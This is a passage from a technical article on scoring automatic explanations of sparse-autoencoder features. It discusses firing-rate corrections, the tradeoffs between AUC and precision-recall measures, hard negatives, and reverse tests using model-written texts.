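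The firing rate may also affect what a high score predicts. Wang and colleagues compared the interpretability scores of 90 SAEs with how well each SAE's features could steer a language model's output towards a chosen concept. All the SAEs had 16k features, so L0 determined the average firing rate. Among the 15 SAEs with an L0 of about 50, where the average feature is active on 0.3 per cent of tokens, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two scores was 0.54. It was 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and −0.22 at 520, where the average firing rate is 3 per cent. With only 15 SAEs at each level, the last two figures are compatible with no correlation. Interpretability scores might become less informative as features fire more often, but steering might also work differently in dense SAEs.

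### Correcting for the firing rate

A tester can estimate precision in ordinary text from a balanced test by reweighting it. If the test has n₁ activating and n₀ non-activating texts, and π is the share of ordinary texts that activate the feature, each activating text gets a weight of π/n₁ and each non-activating text a weight of (1 − π)/n₀. The weights add up to 1, and the tester can use them in place of counts to calculate any count-based measure, including F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve.

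Take a feature that fires on 1 per cent of texts, and a test with 100 texts of each kind that produces 90 hits and two false alarms. The test's own precision is 90/92, or 98 per cent. After reweighting, each activating text counts for 0.0001 and each negative for 0.0099, so precision is

(90 × 0.0001) / (90 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.0099) = 31%

The estimate changes greatly with small changes in the number of false alarms. It would be 100 per cent with none, 48 per cent with one and 23 per cent with three. If there are none, the tester should also report the lower limit from the zero-false-alarm calculation.

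Reweighting also requires the activating and non-activating texts in the test to be representative of those in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues meet this requirement for activating texts by taking ten from each tenth of the feature's activations. SAEBench favors strong activations, so its hit rate may be too high. Choosing difficult non-activating texts would make F too high, and correcting it requires knowing how common such texts are.

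A feature's firing rate depends on the corpus. When Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131k features over 10 million tokens of web text, on average 15 per cent of the features in each layer never fired. On a different corpus, closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1 per cent. Precision therefore depends on the kind of text, just as the predictive value of a prenatal test depends on the group of mothers tested, and papers that report a precision should state both the corpus and the firing rate.

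For measures whose floor moves, a tester can subtract the floor and rescale:

corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

Rescaling sets the floor, which is the score of the best constant answer, to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1. A SAEBench score of 0.786 becomes 0.25 if none of the random texts activate the feature, but 0.50 if two of them do. An F1 of 0.5 on a random sample becomes 0.07 for a feature that fires on 30 per cent of texts. Rescaling does not reduce random error. With 14 texts and a floor of 0.714, a single answer changes the score by 0.07 before rescaling and by 0.25 after it.

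Even corrected scores may differ between rare and frequent features for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations, so scores should be compared within bands of firing rate. Suppose two SAEs both average 0.80 on rare features and 0.60 on frequent ones. If 80 per cent of the features in the first SAE are rare, and 50 per cent in the second, their overall averages are 0.76 and 0.70. Comparing them band by band removes the difference. Someone choosing an SAE might still reasonably care about the overall average, because having more features that people can understand is an advantage, but a higher average doesn't show that the explainer is better. The bands also need to cover the whole range of firing rates, since a comparison confined to very frequent features, like the first one in the Boltz-1 study, may find no difference simply because everything in that band scores badly.

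## Which summary measures notice an explanation that is too broad or too narrow?

Suppose a neuron in an image model fires only on pets. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses this imaginary neuron to compare possible explanations on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Dog" is too narrow, "pet" is right and "animal" is too broad. The table shows the scores if a scorer applies each explanation correctly. The last column gives intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

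| Explanation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Balanced accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| "pet" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hit rate is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet" and "dog". Balanced accuracy and IoU are both highest for "pet". But half of these pictures activate the neuron, and balanced accuracy does much worse when a neuron rarely fires.

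On a plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, "dog" is at (0, 0.67), "pet" at (0, 1) and "animal" at (1, 1). Each explanation covers everything the previous one covers, so the point can only move up, to the right, or both. Lowering a scorer's threshold has the same effect, so a series of increasingly broad explanations traces a curve much like an ROC curve.

A measure of an explanation should not depend on the threshold, which is a property of the scorer, but it should change when the explanation is too broad or too narrow. A measure that is constant along an ROC curve, such as d′, can miss both kinds of change. For example, a narrow explanation with H = 0.69 and F = 0.067 and a broad one with H = 0.93 and F = 0.31 both have a d′ of about 2. If the feature fires on 1 per cent of texts, the narrow explanation has a precision of 9 per cent and the broad one has a precision of 3 per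 cent.

With graded answers, each explanation has its own ROC curve. A scorer that takes "animal" literally gives all six pictures the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, while the AUC for "dog" is 0.83. In this example, the AUC doesn't depend on the scorer's threshold but still depends on how broad the explanation is. Breadth might affect it less if the scorer also considers how typical each picture is. For example, rating dogs and cats as better examples of animals than flamingos would raise the AUC of "animal", although the explanation doesn't mention pets.

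### How the choice of examples affects breadth

An explanation's breadth depends partly on which texts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues got narrower explanations when they showed the explainer only a feature's strongest activations. The median scores of the narrower and broader explanations differ only slightly.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
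| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Broader explanations score higher on fuzzing and detection, while narrower ones score higher on the embedding score, an AUC. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. In the last row, the middle half of the detection scores runs from 0.64 to 0.85.

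A small lead in detection can disappear once the calculation includes the firing rate. With invented rates of H = 0.68 and F = 0.20 for the broad explanations and H = 0.54 and F = 0.10 for the narrow ones, the balanced accuracies are 0.74 and 0.72, the same as the medians in the table. For a feature that fires on 1 per cent of texts, precision is 3.3 per cent with the broad explanation and 5.2 per cent with the narrow one. F1 is 0.06 and 0.09, which reverses the ranking by balanced accuracy.

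### Removing and adding labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* presents NeuronEval, a framework that treats almost every test of an explanation as a comparison between two lists, one of the neuron's activation on each input and one of labels recording whether the explanation fits each input. A measure turns the two lists into a score. To test whether a measure detects explanations that are too broad or too narrow, the study corrupts the labels of a correct explanation and checks whether the score falls.

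Suppose the correct explanation fits 100 of 10,000 inputs.

1. In the missing-labels test, each of the 100 positive labels has a one-half chance of removal. About 50 remain, as if the explanation were too narrow.
2. In the extra-labels test, all 100 stay, and each of the other 9,900 inputs gains a positive label with a probability of 100/9,900. The explanation now fits about 200 inputs, as if it were too broad.
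3. The tester recalculates the score, on a scale where the measure's lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1.
4. The measure succeeds on that neuron if the score has fallen by more than 0.001.

A measure passes if it succeeds on more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. It must do this both on real neurons, averaged over eight combinations of model and data set, and on simulated neurons that match their explanations exactly. The labels come from the data sets, so no scorer's threshold affects the results.

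The next table gives the success rates for real neurons. Its last column comes from a second experiment, described below. "Swapped" means the feature and the explanation trade roles, so the measure treats the activations as a prediction of whether the explanation fits.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
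| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Hit rate (recall) | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy, swapped | 64% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| AUC, swapped | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
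| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | 0.34 |
| Weighted mutual information | 96% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Precision-recall area, swapped | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |

Only the first five measures pass every test. The last measure does well on real neurons but fails on simulated neurons that fire on half of all inputs. Weighted mutual information, which rewards an explanation for fitting activating inputs and penalises it for being common, passes or fails depending on its settings. Ordinary correlation passes unless the sample consists of top and random inputs, in which case it fails for the reasons given in the discussion of the "stop" neuron.

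The results behind these averages vary widely. Balanced accuracy detected the extra labels for every neuron tested on bird pictures, where each concept appears in at least 5 per cent of the images, but for only about 10 per cent of the neurons in two GPT-2 models. Its average of 54 per cent therefore depends on how many of the data sets contain common concepts. The passing measures also perform poorly in some cases. On the final layer of a network that classifies places, F1 detected missing labels for only 57 per cent of neurons.

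Random labels are a crude model of a bad explanation, because real explanations err in meaningful ways. An explanation might say "bird" when the neuron responds only to flying birds, or mention only one of several things that activate it. The study repeated the extra-labels test with broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. It describes the results as essentially identical, and the same measures pass. But balanced accuracy detected 65 per cent of the broader categories and none of the random additions, while AUC detected 52 per cent of the broader categories and 17 per cent of the random additions.

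Size may explain part of the difference. Each class in this data set covers 0.1 per cent of the pictures, and doubling an explanation that narrow lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005. A broader category of four classes would lower it by 0.0015, enough to count as a success.

### Neurons with a known function

The second experiment uses neurons whose correct explanation is already known. Most are in a network's final layer, where each neuron stands for one answer, such as a type of object or the next word. The study scores every neuron with every explanation on a list and checks whether the correct pairs score higher than the incorrect ones. The result is summarised as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one and close to 0 if scores are random. Averaged over ten settings, this area is 0.88 when pairs are scored by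 correlation and 0.77 when they are scored by AUC.

In this experiment, almost every measure separated correct from incorrect explanations nearly perfectly when each of the 1,000 neurons represented a single ImageNet class. Adding broader categories, both as neurons and as explanations, lowered the hit rate's result from 0.999 to 0.083 and AUC's from 0.997 to 0.714, but F1's only to 0.876 and correlation's only to 0.940. When the list of explanations includes "dog" as well as each breed, "dog" can get a nearly perfect AUC for a neuron that represents one breed.

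A measure that does well here can still fail elsewhere. Cosine similarity came second, but adding 1 to every activation lowered its result on one set of neurons from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation did not change, because it subtracts the average first. Final-layer neurons may also differ from the hidden features that most researchers want to explain.

### Why AUC barely reacts to a doubled explanation

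Take an explanation that fits exactly the texts that activate a feature, so H = 1 and F = 0. Now double its reach by adding as many non-activating texts as there are activating ones. With a firing rate of π, the false-alarm rate becomes

F = π / (1 − π)

With yes-or-no labels, AUC equals balanced accuracy, (H + 1 − F)/2. It therefore falls by

π / (2(1 − π))

The drop is 0.125 for a feature that fires on 20 per cent of texts, but only 0.0005 for one that fires on 0.1 per cent. In the study's own simulation, AUC drops by 0.0008 at that lower rate, which is also too small to count. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases, because half of the texts that fit the explanation do not activate the feature.

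If the explanation instead misses half the texts on which the feature fires, AUC falls by 0.25 at any firing rate. The next table compares the two errors for a feature that fires on 0.1 per cent of texts, with all activations and labels set to 0 or 1.

| Measure | Half the reach | Exact | Double the reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9995 |
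| AUC, swapped | 0.9997 | 1 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Halving this explanation lowers its AUC about 500 times as much as doubling it does. A broad explanation would lose as much as the halved one only if it fit every activating text and half of all the others. An explanation that vague would be useless, yet it would score 0.75, the same as one that correctly describes half of what the feature responds to.

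F1, correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve treat overly broad and overly narrow explanations alike, so they do not show which error has occurred. Someone who wants to improve the explanation needs the hit rate and precision separately.

### The case for AUC

AUC still scores the exact explanation higher than the doubled one, at 1 against 0.9995. It fails the test because the study chose to require a drop of at least 0.001. On the final layer of one image classifier, AUC detected extra labels for 29 per cent of neurons and balanced accuracy for 23 per cent. When the study reduced the required drop to 0.0001, AUC detected them for 85 per cent of neurons and balanced accuracy for nearly 100 per cent.

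According to the study, a sound measure should have a minimum drop that holds at every firing rate. AUC has none, because its drop shrinks towards zero as features become rarer, whereas F1 always falls by a third. This standard is reasonable when data are limited. A drop of 0.0005 is far smaller than the random error in an ordinary detection test, so the test would often rank explanations in the wrong order.

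But changing the measure does not solve that problem. With 100 random negatives, the doubled explanation would usually produce no false alarms, and precision and F1 would look perfect too. The measures that passed did so partly because the study calculated them on large labelled data sets.

The passing measures also depend on the firing rate. Take a scorer with H = 0.8 and F = 0.01 for three features.

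| Firing rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.895 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 0.895 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The scorer distinguishes the two kinds of text equally well in every row, but F1 and correlation make the rarest feature look badly explained. This does no harm when comparing explanations of the same feature, because they share the same firing rate. It can seriously distort comparisons between features or between SAEs, so those comparisons need the firing-rate bands described in the previous section.

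### ROC or precision-recall?

Other fields have argued about the same choice. In a simulation by Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, two classifiers both had an AUC of 0.8, but one was much better at placing positives at the very top of its ranking. Their score distributions give these ROC curves:

- good at the top: H = F^(1/4)
- poor at the top: H = 1 − (1 − F)⁴

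At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the first classifier finds 32 per cent of the positives and the second only 4 per cent. The second makes up the difference at more lenient thresholds, so the two have the same total area under the ROC curve. For a rare feature, however, those thresholds would produce far more false alarms than hits.

An ROC curve also stays the same however many negatives there are, but a precision-recall curve changes. At one point on its ROC curve, the second classifier finds half of the positives and wrongly accepts 16 per cent of the negatives. Its precision is then about 75 per cent with equal numbers of each, but about 25 per cent with ten times as many negatives as positives.

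AUC and precision-recall area can rank classifiers differently. Saito and Rehmsmeier used 111 positives and 13,444 negatives to test programs that search for microRNA genes. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and the highest precision-recall area, 0.106.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common belief that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that stated this belief, of which 167 cited nothing for it. Their argument starts from two formulas. Set the threshold to the evidence of each activating text in turn, and let F be the false-alarm rate at that threshold and Y the share of all texts above it. Then

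AUC = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F/Y

The second formula divides each false-alarm rate by Y, which is small when the threshold is strict, so false alarms near the top of the ranking count for more. AUC weights all false alarms equally.

In a small invented example, a scorer ranks six texts from best to worst fit, and only the second and sixth activate the feature. AUC is 0.375, and swapping either the first two texts or the last two raises it to 0.5. The precision-recall area starts at 0.42. Swapping the first two texts raises it to 0.67, but swapping the last two raises it only to 0.45.

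McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUC when nobody knows how people will use a classifier, or when missing a positive is especially serious. They recommend the precision-recall area for searching documents and other tasks where false alarms are a serious problem. They warn that the precision-recall area can favour improvements in groups where positives are common. For a feature that fires often in legal texts and occasionally elsewhere, a better description of the legal cases might raise the score much more than a better description of the rest.

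*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends ROC analysis on the different ground that random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the proportion of positives. This is an advantage for comparing features, but it doesn't make AUC better at detecting an explanation that is too broad. The texts that such an explanation wrongly flags tend to rank near the top, because they do fit the explanation. By the standard that McDermott and colleagues propose, the precision-recall area is therefore better for detecting excess breadth, more because of where the mistakes rank than because the feature is rare.

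### Partial AUC

Another option is to keep the ROC curve but measure only the part with few false alarms. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* defines a partial area over a chosen range of either false-alarm rates or hit rates. If the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to a limit β, a perfect classifier has an area of β and a random one has β²/2. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives a formula that restores the usual scale, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection:

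standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2))

With a limit of 1 per cent, the two simulated classifiers that shared an AUC of 0.8 score 0.62 and 0.51, so the second is barely better than guessing in the region that matters for a rare feature.

The partial area also falls more than the ordinary AUC when an explanation is too broad. For a feature that fires on 0.1 per cent of texts, doubling the number of texts an exact explanation covers lowers the ordinary AUC by 0.0005, but lowers the standardised partial area by 0.025 if the limit is 1 per cent. If the limit is π/(1 − π), here about 0.1 per cent, the partial area falls by 0.25. Halving the number of texts covered also lowers it by 0.25, so at that limit the two errors reduce the score almost equally.

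A limit this low requires a lot of data, because only about one negative in 1,000 falls within it. A test with 100 negatives can't measure a false-alarm rate between 0 and 1 per cent. The choice of limit can also affect the conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical comparison in which two ROC curves differed significantly at a false-alarm rate of exactly 10 per cent, but not over the range from 0 to 10 per cent.

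They also object that the usual partial area can't be read, as AUC can, as the share of correctly ordered pairs. Their alternative preserves a version of that meaning by averaging the area below the chosen part of the curve with the area to its right. If an analyst divides the whole curve into pieces, their values on this measure add up to the full AUC. This makes the measure easier to interpret, but the analyst still has to choose the range.

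### Swapping the feature and the explanation

The swapped AUC checks whether a text that fits the explanation has a higher activation than one that does not. If the explanation is twice as broad as it should be, half of the texts that fit it do not activate the feature. Most comparisons involving those texts are ties, so the swapped AUC falls to 0.75 however rare the feature is. If the explanation is too narrow, the texts it misses are a tiny share of the texts that do not fit it, so the score hardly changes.

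Since the two versions have opposite weaknesses, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* combines them in a harmonic mean, as F1 combines precision and the hit rate. For the 0.1 per cent feature, the result is 0.86 whether the explanation is half or double the correct breadth. The combined score passed both tests on simulated neurons. On known neurons that included broader categories, it reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for ordinary AUC. But when a vision model rather than people supplied the labels, it reached 0.66 and ordinary AUC 0.69, so the advantage may depend on accurate labels.

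Swapping the roles also makes the result depend on the scorer's threshold again. The swapped AUC uses graded activations, but it requires a yes-or-no judgement of whether each text fits the explanation. Suppose an explanation is exact and the feature fires on 0.1 per cent of texts. A lenient scorer that accepts every activating text and one in 1,000 non-activating texts lowers the swapped AUC by 0.25, the same drop as doubling the explanation's reach. Precision and F1 also depend on the threshold. The precision-recall area does not if the scorer gives graded answers, because it depends only on how the texts are ranked and on the proportions of activating and non-activating texts. It is therefore the better single measure for choosing among explanations of one feature, provided that the test has enough negatives and the tester weights them to match the firing rate.

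## Which texts should an explanation be tested against?

Doctors have often welcomed new diagnostic tests and later found them useless. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) traced part of the problem to the choice of people in the early studies, with the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for bowel cancer, as one example. Even a crude test will separate patients who are obviously ill from volunteers who are obviously healthy. But doctors use the test on people who all have symptoms, many of them from some other disease, and it makes far more mistakes in that group. This distortion is called spectrum bias.

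Most random texts have nothing in common with the texts that activate a feature, so a scorer in a detection test can reject them with only a vague idea of what the feature does. Random texts are still a common choice. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for diagnosing bad explanations, uses randomly sampled non-activating texts to score the explanations of 16,384 features.

Sensitivity depends on which non-activating texts are used as negatives. Suppose that, for the same explanation and scorer, the evidence has a mean of 2 for activating texts, 0 for random texts, and 1.5 for texts that resemble the activating ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. Against random texts, d′ is 2 and the AUC is 0.92, but against similar texts, d′ falls to 0.5 and the AUC to 0.64.

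A few texts that resemble the activating texts barely change the AUC of a random sample, because the AUC for a mixture of negatives is the weighted average of the AUCs for each kind. If one negative in 100 is a similar text, the AUC falls only from 0.921 to 0.919. A tester who wants to know how an explanation handles similar texts has to look for them and score them separately.

There are several ways to find such hard negatives. The invented examples below are for a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "can't".

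| Source of the negative | Example |
|---|---|
| Random text | "The museum opens at ten on Sundays." |
| Text similar to an activating one | "The rain will stop by noon." |
| Text that activates a similar feature | "She never gave up." |
| Text that a model writes to fall just outside the explanation | "I don't quit easily." |

Only the second text would cause a false alarm for the explanation "the word stop". Each source exposes some mistakes and misses others.

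### Searching for similar texts

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select negative sentences by similarity, so that a wrong explanation is more likely to fail. They argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to miss when a feature responds to several unrelated things. They also report that close negatives expose biases in existing methods.

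In a simple search of this kind, the tester uses an embedding model to find the texts in a corpus most similar to the activating ones, and keeps those on which the feature is inactive. Embedding models mostly compare subject matter, so a search starting from "don't stop believing" might return texts about hope and perseverance that never use the word "stop". Those texts would expose a mistake in the explanation "encouragement" but not in "the word stop". For a feature that seems to depend on a particular word, searching for that word takes less compute and is more likely to find the mistake.

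*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looks for counterexamples to claims that a feature represents reasoning. The researchers insert tokens into texts and use a language model to guide the search. If a few inserted words make a "reasoning" feature fire on a text that contains no reasoning, the feature probably responds to those words.

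### Borrowing texts from a neighbouring feature

An SAE offers another way to find similar texts. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstructed activations when it fires. Features with similar directions change the reconstruction in similar ways and often fire on related text. A tester can therefore use texts on which a feature with a similar direction fires but the feature under test does not.

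*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for both random and hard negatives. It tests each explanation on up to 50 activating examples, 50 random inactive examples, and up to 50 hard negatives, where the explained feature is inactive but one with a similar decoder direction fires. Each example is one token with up to 32 tokens before it. The next table gives the mean AUC for 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight language models, averaged over the models.

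| Explainer and scorer | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Hard negatives remove between 30 and 39 per cent of the scorer's advantage over guessing. They also remove the first pair of models' advantage over the second, so someone who used only random negatives would miss that the first pair works better only on texts that are easier to tell apart.

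The choice of negatives can also change the assessment of an SAE. The study's main proposal is to train the SAE after removing the direction in which the model's activations vary most. The next table compares standard SAEs with those trained this way, using the 100 features whose removal harms the language model most.

| Language model | Explainer | Random negatives, standard → modified | Hard negatives, standard → modified |
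|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Qwen | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.411 → 0.633 |
| GPT-2 | Mistral | 0.665 → 0.715 | 0.629 → 0.619 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.509 → 0.629 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral | 0.586 → 0.699 | 0.625 → 0.621 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.780 → 0.599 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral | 0.831 → 0.733 | 0.779 → 0.581 |

When Mistral writes the explanations, the modification's gains on GPT-2 and Qwen become small losses with hard negatives. These reversals are probably noise, since the 95 per cent interval for GPT-2's gain with random negatives already runs from 0.008 to 0.092. On Llama, the modification lowers scores, and hard negatives roughly double the loss. The original and modified SAEs also have different neighbouring features and therefore different hard negatives, so part of the change between random and hard negatives may come from the modified SAE's negatives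 being harder.

Negatives chosen to be hard are not always harder than random ones. For the standard SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral writing the explanations, the AUC is 0.586 with random negatives and 0.625 with hard ones. A tester should check that a supposedly hard set lowers scores before relying on it.

A low score against a neighbour's texts may also come from a flaw in the SAE. Kim and colleagues discuss feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept doesn't fire when a more specific feature does. A mathematics feature might fire on most mathematical text but not on algebra, which has its own feature. Texts about algebra would then serve as hard negatives for the mathematics feature, and a scorer using the sensible explanation "mathematics" would wrongly predict that the feature fires on all of them.

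The explanation "mathematics other than algebra" would solve that problem, but some divisions between features can't be put into words. Kim and colleagues use the term "incoherent splitting" for cases where two features share one concept with no clear boundary between them. They show a pair of features that both respond to tokens starting with "sta". If the division between two such features is arbitrary, no short explanation could separate their texts. In DECODE, a person therefore compares pairs of similar features before judging any explanations.

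### One label for many features

In a large SAE, an explanation can be accurate and still not distinguish its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand, using only 235 different labels. Of these features, 82 per cent shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Notes on some of these features include distinguishing details that the label leaves out, such as "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages".

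McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, and the missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

These figures probably overstate the problem within a single SAE. The features come from two language models and many layers, and the 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 of those layers. A model may well represent plural nouns in several layers, in which case the repeated label is correct. The most common labels are also nearly all about grammatical number or gender ("plural animate nouns", "promotes singular verbs"), so the collection is far from a random sample. But an SAE with millions of features has many more chances for overlap than a collection of 722.

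McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether an explanation can separate a feature from its nearest neighbours:

1. Find the k features that overlap most with the feature under test, as measured by the intersection over union (IoU) of the texts that activate them.
2. For each neighbour, draw pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the feature under test, and the other activates only the neighbour.
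3. Ask a scorer how likely each text is to activate the feature, given the explanation.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the correct text gets the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

This test is a forced choice with hard negatives, so the scorer's threshold does not matter. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it takes 64 judgements per feature. Suppose one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour fires on plural nouns in biology. The explanation "plural nouns" fits both texts in every pair, so it scores about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

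However, the explanation "algebra" would also score close to 1, although it omits the plural nouns. An explanation scores well if it names what distinguishes a feature from its neighbours, even if it leaves out what they have in common. McCann recommends using this score alongside the existing ones, and an ordinary detection or fuzzing test would be needed to catch the omission.

The choice of neighbours also matters. Two features that divide a concept between them may never fire on the same text. McCann's method would not pair them, because their overlap is zero, but comparing decoder directions might. McCann expects different ways of choosing neighbours to rank explanations similarly, but has not tested this or tried the score on any explanations.

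McCann also suggests dividing an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share its label. This correction requires no new judgements, but it penalises accurate labels. Ten features in the collection have the label "she". If all ten respond to "she" and have a detection score of 0.95, the correction reduces each score to 0.095. Even sharing a label with one other feature would reduce 0.95 to 0.475, below the 0.5 that a useless but unique explanation gets by chance on a balanced test.

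The correction is also easy to avoid. It counts only identical labels, so it would treat "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural" as different. Automatic explanations are often whole sentences and may rarely match word for word, so the correction could do nothing even if many of them meant the same thing. The number of features with the same label is worth reporting, but it should not be part of the score.

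### Writing texts from the explanation

In the tests so far, a scorer judges whether given texts fit the explanation. In the reverse test, a language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the tester runs the network to see whether the feature fires on them. The result depends on the network's activations, so no scorer's threshold is involved.

This test is good at detecting explanations that are too broad. The share of model-written texts that activate the feature resembles precision, because both measure how often the feature fires on texts that fit the explanation. In the earlier bankruptcy example, the explanation "legal and financial writing" had a balanced accuracy of 0.975 but a precision of only 2 per cent. If a model wrote ten typical legal and financial texts, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none activated the feature. Ten model-written texts can therefore reveal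 a problem that might take thousands of random negatives to measure.

*SAEExplainer* gives two examples. Neuronpedia explained one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that explanation did not activate the feature at all. Texts written from a narrower explanation, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. The baseline explanation of another feature, "third-person singular verbs", also failed. That feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

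Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, turn the reverse test into a score called clarity. They compare the feature's activations on written texts with its activations on random natural texts:

clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

If activations are either on or off, and the feature fires on a share p of written texts and a share q of random ones, clarity is |p − q|. For a rare feature, q is close to zero, so clarity is roughly p, the share of written texts that activate it.

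Two of their other measures use natural texts, which a language model rates for how clearly they express the explanation. Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity to compare activations on texts that clearly express the explanation with those on texts that do not. Purity is the area under the precision-recall curve for predicting from the activation whether a text fits the explanation.

Some SAE features scored low on clarity but moderate to high on the other two measures. One responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its explanation was "belt". The explanation looked right on natural text because strongly activating texts contained the word. But a model asked to write about belts was unlikely to use the idiom, so its texts were unlikely to activate the feature.

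Larger SAEs can also score lower on the reverse test, even though detection scores tend to rise with SAE size, as an earlier section described. When Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's explanations for SAEs with 16k and 65k features, mean clarity fell from 0.43 to 0.29, while responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. They suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder for an explainer to state the exact concept. Testing against random negatives would seldom reveal this imprecision.

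### When the feature is at fault

If a written text does not activate a feature, the explanation may be wrong or the feature may be unreliable. The test by Tian and colleagues from the first section isolates the second possibility because it doesn't use an explanation. Most features responded well, but 23 of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores fired on a fifth or fewer of the new texts.

Human raters compared new texts with real activating examples, without knowing where each text came from, to check whether the writing explained why some texts failed to activate their features. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 written texts that failed as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate the feature. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features. But the study covers only the 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features that are fairly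 common and still fire when the text around them is shortened.

Larger SAEs also do worse on this test. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, features fired on an average of 92 to 94 per cent of the new texts with 65k features, and 85 to 87 per cent with a million. Part of a fall in clarity could therefore be unrelated to the explanations.

A tester can separate the two problems by writing one set of texts from the explanation and another from activating examples. If the feature fires on 30 per cent of the first set and 90 per cent of the second, the explanation is probably the problem. If it fires on 30 per cent of both, a better explanation may not help. In early experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatic explanation to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to explanations that were too general or imprecise.

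### Do written texts favour narrow explanations?

The reverse test cannot show what an explanation leaves out. Texts written from the explanation "the word stop after don't" would all activate the "don't stop" feature, so the explanation would get a perfect score even though the feature also activates on "can't stop".

One remedy is to have a model also write texts that fall just outside the explanation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, do this with an agent that writes and revises explanations. They calculate two rates:

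activation coverage = share of texts written to fit the explanation that activate the feature

boundary rejection = share of texts written to fall just outside it that do not

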